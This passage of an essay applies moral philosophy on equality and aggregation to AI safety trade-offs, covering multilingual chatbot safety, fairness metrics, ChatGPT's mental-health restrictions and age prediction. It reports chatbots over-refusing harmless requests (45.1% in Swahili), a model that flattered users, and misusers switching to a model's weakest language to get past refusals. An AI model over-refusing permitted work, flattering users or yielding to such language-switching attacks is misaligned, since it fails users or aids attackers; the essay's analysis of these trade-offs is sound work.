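Someone who cared only about equality would choose outcome 1, and a utilitarian would rank it last. Most pluralists would rank it second. They would give up a tiny amount of equality to reach outcome 2, but would not accept the large gap in outcome 3 to raise the average by half a point.

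Parfit calls pluralists "Moderates" if they think that inequality never makes an outcome worse overall when it is worse for nobody. Moderates can still give equality weight. If nobody loses, a gap can grow only because some people gain, so a large loss of equality comes with a large gain in well-being. If everyone starts at 100, for example, raising half the people to 200 creates a much larger gap than raising them to 101, but also a much larger benefit. A Moderate can accept both changes and still prefer everyone at 100 to an outcome with half at 70 and half at 200, although its average is 135. Half the people are worse off in that outcome, so the loss of equality can outweigh the higher average.

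A Moderate would therefore choose version A over C. Closing the 35-point gap has some value, but it matters less than 900 people losing 35 points each. Only a "Strong" egalitarian, who thinks inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when nobody is worse off, could defend releasing C. For a developer, whether C is better in one small way matters less than what the metric includes. A developer who measures only the gap leaves out the second value that a pluralist would weigh against equality.

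### Domination and status

O'Neill agrees that a bare difference between two numbers is no reason for concern, but thinks egalitarians should care about how inequality affects people's relations. Inequality can mark some people as inferiors, give others power over them, weaken their self-respect, make them servile, and damage fellow feeling in a society. Reducing inequality nearly always reduces some of these evils, so levelling down in real societies will nearly always do somebody some good.

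Suppose that in a rich but class-divided society, half the people have a well-being of 100 and the other half 150, while in a classless society everyone has 99. O'Neill holds that there is a reason to prefer the classless society, even though everyone is worse off overall, because it ends servility and domination. He thinks relations between equals could be valuable even if no individual gained from them in any respect.

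O'Neill accepts that levelling down has nothing in its favour in one kind of case. Everyone's well-being falls to 75, and two groups take turns oppressing each other, where before one class ruled another. The gap in well-being is gone, but nobody gains and people's relations are worse than before.

Degrading a model's English to match its Bengali is much closer to this last case than to the classless society. The same company still makes the decisions for English and Bengali speakers, and Bengali speakers have no more say or standing than before. It would be hard to argue that they gain self-respect because English speakers now get bad advice about an overdose.

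The argument is better for goods whose value depends on how much of them other people have. Suppose two students compete for one scholarship, and one prepares with a chatbot in English and the other in Bengali. Worse tutoring in English would improve the Bengali speaker's chances, so it wouldn't be pure levelling down. But better tutoring in Bengali would also improve those chances, without making the English tutoring worse. Protection from dangerous advice isn't competitive in this way.

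On O'Neill's account, how much a gap matters also depends on how closely people deal with one another. If two groups of staff in the same hospital get unequal service, that could easily turn into a difference in status. The same gap between people who never meet is less concerning on grounds of equality, though the worse-off group may still have an urgent claim to help.

### How fairness methods level down by default

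Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that much of the research on fair machine learning follows the parity rule by default. Most researchers in the field define fairness as narrowing the gap between groups while keeping as much of the original system's accuracy as possible. A system can meet this definition without benefiting anyone, by making the better-served group worse off or even by making every group worse off.

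Their example is a system that predicts who will develop cancer and misses more cases in one group than in the other. Some invented figures show how a standard method could make the system worse. Suppose each group contains 100 people who will develop cancer, and the system finds 90 of them in group 1 and 70 in group 2. The developer requires equal detection rates and can achieve them in two ways.

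| | Found in group 1 | Found in group 2 | Change in missed cancers | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90 | 70 | – | – |
| Find fewer in group 1 | 70 | 70 | +20 | −10 |
| Find more in group 2 | 90 | 90 | −20 | +50 |

If the developer measures accuracy by counting all errors equally, the first fix adds 10 errors and the second adds 30. The method therefore leads to the first fix, which closes the gap with fewer added errors. As a result, 20 more people in group 1 have undetected cancer, and no patient in group 2 is better off.

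The result changes if a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm, as it surely should. Let w be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed cancer. The first fix adds net harm equal to 20w − 10 false alarms, and the second adds 50 − 20w. These are equal when w is 1.5, and above that the second fix is better. Above 2.5, finding more cancers in group 2 is an improvement even without a fairness requirement. In this example, much of the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from treating the two kinds of error as equally serious.

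In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) study when fairness constraints help groups and when they risk levelling down. The outcome can depend on whether the developer can adjust the groups separately. Suppose a chatbot has a single refusal cut-off for all languages, and refuses 95% of harmful requests in English and 60% in Swahili, a gap of 35 points. Raising the cut-off, so that the model refuses less, might reduce the rates to 40% and 20%. The gap would shrink to 20 points, but both groups would be less safe. With a separate cut-off for Swahili, the developer could narrow the gap by raising only the Swahili refusal rate.

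### Four reasons against levelling down, and the exceptions

Mittelstadt and colleagues reject levelling down for four reasons besides the lost performance. It can stigmatise the disadvantaged group, weaken solidarity between groups, show unequal concern for people, and waste an opportunity to achieve a more substantial kind of equality.

Equal treatment can still stigmatise. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them, and in 1971 the Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson*, partly because it affected Black and white residents alike. But the closure showed that the city would rather have no public pools than let Black and white residents swim together. O'Neill's concern with status therefore counts against levelling down here, because the equal outcome was an insult to Black residents, who were already worse off.

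A chatbot developer would rarely have such a motive, but lowering quality could still weaken solidarity among users. If English speakers learned that their answers had become less reliable to improve a fairness score, some would blame speakers of other languages, who had gained nothing. The team would also have less reason to collect Bengali safety data once its dashboard showed no gap, even though Bengali speakers would be as exposed to harm as before.

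A loss to a strong group may still be justified in some cases. Levelling down is easier to defend for competitive goods, as in the scholarship example, or where a shared loss would change how people treat one another. Mittelstadt and colleagues would also accept a loss to one group when it is causally necessary to help another. A developer who relies on such an exception has to show that the loss has the intended effect, but Mittelstadt and colleagues found that fairness researchers generally don't measure or report enough to show this. They propose setting a minimum rate for every group, so that a system can't pass by failing the better-served group more often.

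### Equal error rates as a view about justice

Supporters of equal error rates have a possible defence. The philosopher Sune Holm (2023), in *Egalitarianism and Algorithmic Fairness*, treats the criticism of such metrics as a form of the levelling-down objection and interprets the metrics as a kind of deontic egalitarianism. On this reading, someone who wants a cancer test to have equal error rates is claiming that whoever runs the test owes the two groups equal treatment. They don't have to believe that missing more cancers in group 1 makes the world better in any way.

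This reading avoids Parfit's version of the objection, but O'Neill's version about reasons for action still applies. If equal treatment gives the hospital a reason to miss 20 more cancers, patients in group 1 can ask what that reason is, since nobody in group 2 benefits. The most defensible answer is that group 2 has a claim to better detection. A metric that only compares the two rates doesn't capture that claim, because lowering group 1's rate satisfies the metric as well as raising group 2's does.

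A gap in error rates can still be useful evidence. A large gap may reveal that a company skipped its tests in Bengali, which would be unfair treatment even if the company meant no harm. An auditor can then use the gap to decide where to look, and the remedy is for the company to do the work it skipped.

### Meta's settlement over housing adverts

A legal agreement can contain the same flaw as a metric. In 2022, Meta settled a US Department of Justice case alleging that its advertising system discriminated in showing housing adverts. Meta agreed to build a system that reduces the difference between the people eligible to see an advert and the people shown it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined both the settlement's terms and the new system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

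They found that the terms allow Meta to reduce disparities by reducing overall access to opportunities. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible to see an advert for flats, but it reaches 600 men and 400 women. Showing it to 200 fewer men would make the audience half female, but no more women would see the advert.

The settlement also counts impressions, the number of times the advert appears, instead of the number of people it reaches. If the same 400 women saw the advert an average of 1.5 times each, they would account for 600 impressions, and the figures would again be equal.

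The researchers then bought real adverts to test the system. It reduced the disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers' own alternative method increased exposure for every group and cost advertisers less. Some of the lost reach was therefore avoidable, but an auditor who checked only the agreed measure could not have known this.

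### Testing a loss in English

The levelling-down objection applies to a loss that helps nobody, but many losses in English do help someone. Developers can check by asking whether the weaker group would lose anything if they reversed the strong group's loss. If it wouldn't, the loss does nothing for the weaker group, and developers should reverse it. If it would, the change is a trade-off between the groups, and the objection doesn't apply.

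The four versions from the earlier example give the following results, assuming that no other versions are possible.

| Change | Strong language | Weak language | If the strong language's loss is reversed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 95 → 60 | 60 → 60 | The weak language stays at 60 | Levelling down |
| A to B | 95 → 90 | 60 → 80 | The weak language falls back to 60 | Trade-off |
| B to D | 90 → 82 | 80 → 81 | The weak language falls back to 80 | Trade-off |

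The step from B to D is a trade-off rather than levelling down, because somebody gains from it. It is still hard to justify, because the gain is so small. Critics of such a step should argue that the loss is too large for what it achieves.

A single change can also combine the two. Suppose the developer finds a fifth version that scores 93 in the strong language and 80 in the weak one. Then only two of the five points that English speakers lost in the move from A to B were needed to protect speakers of the weak language. The loss in mathematics from the multilingual safety training described earlier may also be partly unnecessary. If a gentler training method would restore Llama's mathematics score and keep its lower unsafe response rate in Bengali, Bengali speakers do not benefit from the lower score.

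After the same training, Olmo refused 45.1% of harmless requests in Swahili and 10.1% in English. A developer could close that gap by making the model refuse another 35 of every 100 harmless requests in English. The test rules this out as levelling down, because reversing the change would leave Swahili speakers no worse off. Giving up some English fluency to make room for Swahili training data would not be levelling down if the data reduced refusals in Swahili and the model couldn't hold both skills equally well.

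The test depends on reliable measurements. The weak language's one-point gain in version D, for example, could easily be due to chance. Before concluding that reversing a loss would harm nobody, the developer would need to use enough prompts to detect small changes and check refusals as well as unsafe answers.

Holding back an improvement in one language can affect later work on another. Suppose a company has a safer English version ready but delays its release until the Bengali version meets the same standard. If the Bengali team would finish on the same date anyway, the delay exposes English speakers to more unsafe answers and helps nobody. But managers may lose interest in Bengali once the English version is out, and Bengali speakers would then miss out on the improvement. A company that defends the delay should be able to show that it speeds up the Bengali work, for example by comparing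 the team's progress with what happened after earlier releases in which English came out first.

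## When many users lose a little to protect a few from serious harm

A restriction may make a model slightly worse for nearly everyone while protecting a few people from serious harm. The developer then has to decide whether enough small losses can outweigh a few serious ones. OpenAI faced this problem with ChatGPT in 2025.

In October of that year its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, the chatbot had begun to suggest breaks during long conversations and to avoid direct advice on complicated personal issues. Altman conceded that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He wrote that OpenAI would now relax them in most cases because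 it had mitigated the serious problems.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this meant about 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second.

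These people showed signs of a crisis, but ChatGPT did not necessarily cause it or harm them. The counts are also uncertain, because when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users as suicidal, it would add 400,000 people to the total.

OpenAI estimated that an updated model gave 65% fewer bad responses than the August version in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On a deliberately hard set of such conversations, 91% of its responses met the company's standard, up from 77%. The standard is open to dispute, since the clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not report how much usefulness other users had lost, so outsiders could not compare the loss with the gain.

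### What followed in 2026

OpenAI responded mainly by treating some users differently. In January 2026 it began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belonged to people under 18, to restrict those accounts and give adults more freedom. It had also planned an "adult mode" with erotic content, but postponed the launch in March. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the plan, and that the age system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million weekly users under 18, that error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them.

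In August OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which promised to notify parents about dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its October report, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but testers who discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent triggered no alerts. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* that some of those conversations lasted an hour. The accounts were new, so alerts might work better on accounts with a longer history, but a parent who had just set one up would have received no warning.

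After Elon Musk told people to keep their loved ones away from ChatGPT, Sam Altman replied that Musk had previously called it too restrictive, and that OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users while letting everyone benefit. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, objects that this reply treats deaths as an almost inevitable result of having so many users. Landymore adds that OpenAI keeps changing course. For instance, it restored a model known for flattering users after fans complained about its replacement.

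Both sides accept that the restrictions have benefits and drawbacks, but they disagree about how to compare them. Philosophers have studied that question in simpler cases.

### One man in pain and millions of football fans

The best-known case comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) and is quoted in Hart's *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* (2022). Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has crushed Jones's hand, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that still has an hour to run. His injury won't get worse if they wait. Should they rescue him now, and does it matter how many people are watching?

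Most people would rescue Jones at once, however large the audience. But suppose that missing 15 minutes of football is one ten-millionth as bad as what Jones would suffer by waiting. Full aggregation, the view that small losses always add up, then implies that the rescuers should wait whenever more than ten million people are watching. The average rule that Harsanyi defended has this implication, and so does the prioritarian rule, since giving Jones extra weight only raises the number of viewers needed to justify waiting.

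Refusing to add up losses across people has the opposite problem. A rescuer who always helps the person with the strongest claim would save one person from death rather than a billion from paralysis.

Many people want to avoid both results. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) reports a survey that asked 532 people, mainly philosophers and philosophy students, whether enough cases of paraplegia (paralysis of the legs) or enough mild headaches could outweigh one young adult's death.

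| View | Enough paraplegias outweigh a death | Enough headaches outweigh a death | Respondents giving these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average and prioritarian rules | Yes | Yes | 4.1% |
| Maximin | No | No | 31.2% |
| Limited aggregation | Yes | No | 63.9% |

The sample doesn't represent the public, and people interested in the problem were probably more likely to answer. Still, fewer than one in twenty gave the answers that follow from the average rule.

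### Voorhoeve's rule, step by step

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve turned these judgments into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims, introduced by Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. It has five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
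4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it.
5. The right option satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

In the fourth step, Voorhoeve asks whether a person could permissibly put their own claim ahead of a stranger's stronger one. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their only medicine on themselves even if a stranger will die without it, but someone with a headache may not. Claims to avoid paraplegia are therefore relevant to another person's claim to avoid death, and enough of them can outweigh it. Claims to avoid headaches are not relevant, so no number of them can outweigh it.

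The rule combines two ideas about treating people equally. It adds up claims to give every person's well-being the same value, and it compares people one at a time because no single person suffers the combined loss. No football fan misses more than 15 minutes of a match, and the fans' losses do not combine into an experience as bad as Jones's.

### Tomlin's lifeboat

In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) shows that the fourth step is ambiguous when a group contains people with different needs. Suppose a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to death. Suppose also that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment.

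Suppose a lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment, so it heads for the 100. It then learns that someone in that group is also dying. If the crew measures every claim against the strongest one anywhere, the 100 mild claims no longer count, because they are so much weaker than the dying person's. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so learning that someone in the first group is dying means the crew has to abandon that group and save the other.

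Measuring each claim only against the other side's claims avoids this problem but causes another. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment only just outweigh one dying person. Now add one mild claim to the dying person's side and a billion mild claims to the other. The single claim counts because it competes with severe impairments, while the billion don't because they compete with a death. The single claim could therefore tip the decision toward the dying person, despite the billion added to the other side. Tomlin had accepted the rule but gave it up after finding these cases.

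Defenders have since developed a version that considers the strongest claims first. In the lifeboat case, the ten severe impairments are needed to balance the death, which leaves the 100 mild claims unopposed, so the crew keeps going. This works, but it lets very small claims break ties, so if one person is dying on each side, a sore throat on one side would decide who lives. Hart therefore proposes a demanding standard of relevance for outweighing a claim and a looser one for breaking a tie, under which a hundred lost hands could decide between two lives but a sore throat could not.

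### Horton's dilemma

The philosopher Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every rule of this kind faces a "fatal dilemma". Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains the dilemma with a hospital that can treat only one ward and four harms, from most to least severe: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Two claims at one level balance one claim at the level above, and a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels above it.

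| Choice | Ward 1 | Ward 2 | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | Ward 2 |
| Second pair | 100 paraplegias | 1,000 lost fingers | Ward 2 |
| Both pairs combined | 1 death, 100 paraplegias | 5 lost limbs, 1,000 lost fingers | Disputed |

Ward 2 wins both separate contests, so it seems it should win the combined one. But suppose that at first one death is at stake in Ward 1 and 1,000 lost fingers are at stake in Ward 2. Ward 1 wins, because lost fingers aren't relevant to a death. Then 100 people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward 1, and five facing the loss of a limb arrive in Ward 2. If Ward 2 now wins, the hospital has abandoned Ward 1 even though Ward 1 received more new patients than Ward 2, with more serious needs.

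Hart thinks that second result is unacceptable and chooses Ward 1. Hart proposes comparing the most similar claims first. The lost limbs are closest to the paraplegias, so these claims cancel each other as far as possible, leaving nothing to balance the death. Hart accepts that two losing groups can win when combined, and compares this to football, where the team with the better player in every position can still lose.

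Horton also imagined someone who presses buttons to choose which groups to save. If combining the choices can change which groups the person should save, the answer could depend on whether their arms are long enough to press two buttons at once. Hart replies that what matters is whether one choice limits the other. On this view, a developer should judge two changes to a model together if technical limits link them, but not merely because they are due for release on the same day.

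These replies preserve a version of the rule, but it is more complicated than Voorhoeve's five steps. The basic judgment about Jones is still more secure than any formula for extending it.

### The rule applied to a chatbot

Suppose a restriction would save ten lives a year, and the annoyance it causes each of 800 million users is as bad as losing one minute of life. Those minutes add up to about 1,520 years. If each person saved would otherwise have lost 50 years, the restriction saves 500 years. Under full aggregation, the developer should drop the restriction. Keeping it would be justified only if it were expected to save at least 31 lives a year.

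Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, the annoyance doesn't count, because nobody could permissibly choose a slightly better chat over a stranger's life. If annoyance were the restriction's only downside, saving even one life would justify it. Altman's point about lost enjoyment is therefore a weak reason for relaxing the rules, however many users shared the complaint.

But some ordinary users may lose much more. If a chatbot avoids direct advice on personal matters, a woman planning to leave a violent partner may get a vague answer when she needs a clear one. Her claim is relevant, and enough claims like hers could outweigh ten lives. A developer following the rule should therefore look for serious losses among users who seem merely inconvenienced, since an average satisfaction score would hide those losses.

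Small losses can also become serious for one person over time. Tomlin notes that a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may count when weighed against a death, even if a single minor ailment may not. A patient with a chronic illness who gets an evasive answer every week has a stronger claim than someone who gets one a year. Voorhoeve makes the related point that a health service may have good reason to treat colds because a few turn into dangerous lung infections.

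Voorhoeve limits the discussion to naturally occurring harms and to choices whose results are certain. Neither condition holds for a chatbot, and the uncertainty is harder to deal with than the company's role in the harm. If a chatbot encourages a suicide, the company has helped to cause the death, which gives the victim a stronger complaint than someone it merely failed to rescue.

### Small risks to people nobody can identify

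OpenAI can't identify the people a restriction would save. If ten deaths a year were spread at random over 800 million users, each user's annual risk would be one in 80 million. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) cites roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. A year of using the unrestricted chatbot would then be about an eighth as likely to kill a user as one car trip.

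Philosophers disagree about whether to judge such a choice by each person's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to the people affected. Judged by prospects, the restriction looks excessive, because most people would accept that risk to avoid a year of vaguer answers. The other view supports the restriction, because about ten people will die without it and users' annoyance isn't relevant to a death.

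Francis argues that neither standard works alone. In one example, a lottery will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, and a rescuer can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker faces a risk of only one in 10,000, while Ted faces certain death. If only prospects matter, the New Yorkers' claims are too weak to be relevant, so the rescuer should save Ted and let 800 people die.

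Vaccines pose a problem for judging by outcomes. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand, but about 100 children will die from it. If claims to be spared the disease do not count against a claim to be spared death, judging by outcomes implies that nobody should get the vaccine. Francis finds this objection persuasive but not decisive, and adds another.

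In the new case, a rescuer can either prevent 99 million broken fingers or spare people a one-in-100-million risk of death. If only Bill faces the risk, preventing the broken fingers is clearly acceptable. If 99 million people each face it, somebody will very probably die, so on the outcome view the broken fingers no longer count, even though nobody faces a greater risk than Bill did. Whether a claim is relevant then depends on how many people are at risk, but limited aggregation was supposed to determine relevance by comparing people one at a time.

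Francis concludes that a small risk of death should be relevant to a certain death, though its weight depends on how likely the death is. The rescuer can then add up the New Yorkers' risks and save the 800. But the argument about Bill suggests that fairly small losses can count against tiny risks of death, even when many people share those risks. On this reasoning, we can't ignore ordinary users' losses from the restriction, as we could when the deaths were certain.

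The answer then depends heavily on how evenly the risk is spread. If all ten deaths would occur within a fixed group of 1.2 million people, each member's risk is one in 120,000, more than 80 times the risk of a car trip. People in that group have much worse prospects, so they have stronger claims to protection.

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that different cases call for different standards, and that judging an option by each person's prospects suits cases where everyone's claims favor the same option when the decision is made. The vaccine fits that description better than the chatbot does, because every child can expect to benefit from vaccination, whereas a user with severe depression and one who has never been depressed may need different settings.

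If a developer relaxes 100 restrictions, and each change adds a one in 80 million risk of death per user each year, every change may look harmless, but together they would cause about 1,000 deaths a year among 800 million users. Horton later based another objection to limited aggregation on repeated risky choices. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without risk, and rejects the principles about choices over time that the objection relies on. Whoever is right, a developer should add up the risks from all the changes rather than approve each one separately.

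### Treating at-risk users separately

If the developer can correctly identify the people at risk, it can restrict only their conversations, much as a separate refusal cut-off for one language leaves the others unchanged. Everyone else then loses far less. OpenAI already sends some sensitive conversations to safer models.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the 1.2 million users, out of 800 million, who show signs of suicidal intent, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 1.08 million people and miss 120,000. It would also flag about eight million others, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. Restricting only flagged users would still affect about nine million people instead of all 800 million.

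Making the detector more sensitive would protect some of the 120,000 but restrict more people who don't need protection. Under Aggregate Relevant Claims, the developer should accept many false alarms if each only inconveniences a user. That changes if a false alarm cuts someone off from help they depend on.

Age is easier to define than suicidal intent. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a system that estimates a user's age from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and the user's stated age. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its restrictions for teenagers, which cover content such as graphic violence and depictions of self-harm. This protects more minors but also restricts some adults. If the system misclassified 2% of 700 million adults as minors, 14 million would get the restricted version.

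Those adults can restore full access by proving their age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an outside company called Persona checks a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults mind the extra click less than having to hand over more personal details because a chatbot misjudged them.

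Age is also a crude guide to risk, since many people in crisis are adults and most teenagers are not in crisis. Predicting users' mental state would track risk more closely but intrude more on their privacy. Mistakes would also be harder to correct, because an adult mistaken for a minor can prove their age with a passport, while a user wrongly flagged as suicidal has no equivalent proof.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer does next. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems team, told Platformer that ChatGPT might offer a button for contacting a crisis line, so that users wouldn't have to switch to their phone app. Showing that button to eight million people who don't need it would barely inconvenience each of them. Alerting a relative or blocking the conversation would be much worse for them, and could lead people who do need help to stop mentioning suicidal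 thoughts to the chatbot.

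## When attackers can choose the weakest language

Safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks protect other people from the user, unlike safeguards for users in crisis. A user planning an attack has a reason to look for the language in which the model is least safe. A developer who cares about the possible victims therefore has to pay attention to safety in that language, even without special concern for its speakers.

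### Why the average can mislead

Suppose 90% of a model's use is in a language where it answers 1% of harmful requests, and 10% is in a language where it answers 10% of them. The average unsafe response rate, weighted by use, is:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

That figure is right for misusers who write in the same mix of languages as everyone else. A misuser who can switch to the weakest language gets an unsafe answer 10% of the time. The victims of an attack could live anywhere, so people who have never used the model share the risk.

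Now suppose the developer has time for only one of two improvements.

| | Strong language | Weak language | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 10% |
| Improve the strong language | 0.1% | 10% | 1.09% | 10% |
| Improve the weak language | 1% | 5% | 1.4% | 5% |

The first improvement gives the lower average but does nothing about misusers who switch. The second halves their success rate.

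A utilitarian wants to minimise total harm, which depends on the rate that misusers actually get. If s is the share of them who switch to the weakest language, and the rest write in the usual mix, that rate is:

s × highest rate + (1 − s) × average rate

If 10% of misusers switch to the weak language, the current model's rate is 2.71%, above the 1.9% average. Improving the weak language is the better choice once more than about 6% switch, so the argument holds even if most misusers don't.

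A utilitarian, unlike someone who follows maximin as a moral rule, still compares gains with losses, so they would not accept a large loss elsewhere to cut the highest rate from 10% to 9.9%.

Fixing one language may also achieve less than expected. If a third language has a rate of 8%, cutting the weakest language's rate from 10% to 5% lowers the highest rate only to 8%. The weakest language may also be English, as it was for 22 of the 61 configurations Zhang and colleagues tested. A safety team following the argument would then work on English and do nothing for speakers of Bengali or Swahili.

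### Whether the answers are any use

The argument assumes that some misusers do switch to languages in which a model is less safe. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that people planning attacks don't work only in English. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) But it cites no case of someone choosing a language because a model was less safe in it. The assumption is plausible, and waiting for a confirmed case would be a poor way to test it.

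To help an attacker, an unsafe answer must also be coherent and accurate enough to use. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in the weak language, but only 5% of those answers are usable. Attackers then get usable help on 0.5% of requests. If the model gives unsafe answers to only 1% of harmful requests in English, but 80% of those answers are usable, attackers get usable help on 0.8% of requests. English is then the more dangerous language, although its unsafe response rate is a tenth as high.

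Garbled answers like the ones native speakers found in Twi and Amharic therefore offer some accidental protection, but that protection probably won't last. When Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, only 0.32% of its Javanese answers showed signs of incomprehension, and none of its answers in the other nine languages did. As models get better at writing in languages they handle poorly, their unsafe answers in those languages become more useful to attackers.

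For these risks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Testers first establish what someone could do with the knowledge, time and tools they already have, including a web search in the same language. An answer that repeats easily found material adds little, even if a judge marks it as unsafe.

Uplift can also be higher outside English. Some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages, so English tests may understate what a model can provide. In a country with weak controls on access to biological materials, an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could also give an attacker real help.

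### Who gets the extra refusals

Everyone benefits when a model refuses to help with an attack, but the side effects fall on people who use the weak language for ordinary purposes. Suppose a developer lowers the unsafe response rate in that language by making the model more cautious about chemistry, and the change blocks another 5% of harmless chemistry questions. If speakers send ten million such questions a year, they get 500,000 more refusals. Pharmacists, farmers and students lose useful answers, while English speakers get the same protection from attacks with no extra refusals.

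A utilitarian might still accept this if the attacks were serious enough. But a policy that began with the weakest language would have left speakers of that language worse served.

A misuse target on its own could favour blocking a whole language. This would close a real route to dangerous help, rather than just raise a score, but it would greatly harm the language's harmless users. A misuse target therefore needs a limit on over-refusal in each language, measured with technical questions that its speakers actually ask. Narrow safeguards also help, since a rule that covers only detailed assistance with weapons still allows most chemistry questions.

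### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The brief, published on July 7, 2026, covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Tests for these dangers are mostly in English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages and focus on other harms, such as hate speech.

Since nobody can test every language fully, Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers:

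1. Full capability tests for high-priority languages, chosen partly by number of speakers and by where dangerous groups are active.
2. Basic capability tests for a further set.
3. A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, along with targeted research.

Tests of safeguards against deliberate misuse should cover more languages than ordinary use would suggest, because attackers "can exploit any language even where ordinary usage is limited".

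The brief gives no figure for the floor, but the argument implies that it should be the same in every language. If the permitted rate of usable dangerous help is 1% in English and 5% in low-resource languages, a misuser can get the 5% rate by switching languages. A developer can reasonably run fewer capability tests in a small language, but a lower safety standard there would weaken protection for everybody.

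The Frontier Model Forum also advises against a single overall score. Developers should report results separately by language, type of harm and test method, and show how often graders disagreed. They should also test the model and the finished product separately, since a failure could come from the model, the filters around it, or both, and each needs a different repair.

Such tests are difficult to staff because few people have both native fluency and expert knowledge of, say, biology. The test questions can be dangerous in themselves, so sending them to an ordinary translation service could leak sensitive details. Export controls may also restrict who can see them. As a result, the languages with the weakest safeguards will probably also be among the last that anyone tests for severe misuse.

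### The worst rate is often unknown

Even ordinary safety tests are rare in most languages. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which draw on 242 datasets and cover 219 languages. They counted each language in each dataset as one entry and found only about 25 entries for safety or toxicity, nearly all in better-resourced languages. They call safety coverage for low-resource languages "effectively nonexistent".

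An untested language may therefore have a higher rate than any the developer has measured. Using more prompts per language reduces chance errors but does not measure the rates in untested languages.

International testing has started to fill the gap, though the countries whose languages need testing don't always control it. In the multi-country exercise described earlier, officials tested two open models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. According to Frontier Model Forum, safeguards against jailbreaking were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. The model used to judge responses also differed noticeably from human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

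Singapore led the exercise and ran the tests on its own platform. Kenya graded the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no record that Kenya chose the models, defined the measures, repeated the tests or had a right to do so. Kenya would have depended on somebody else to find out if a later version of a model became less safe in Swahili.

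### What companies promised in New Delhi

On February 19, 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at an international summit. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers among the signatories.

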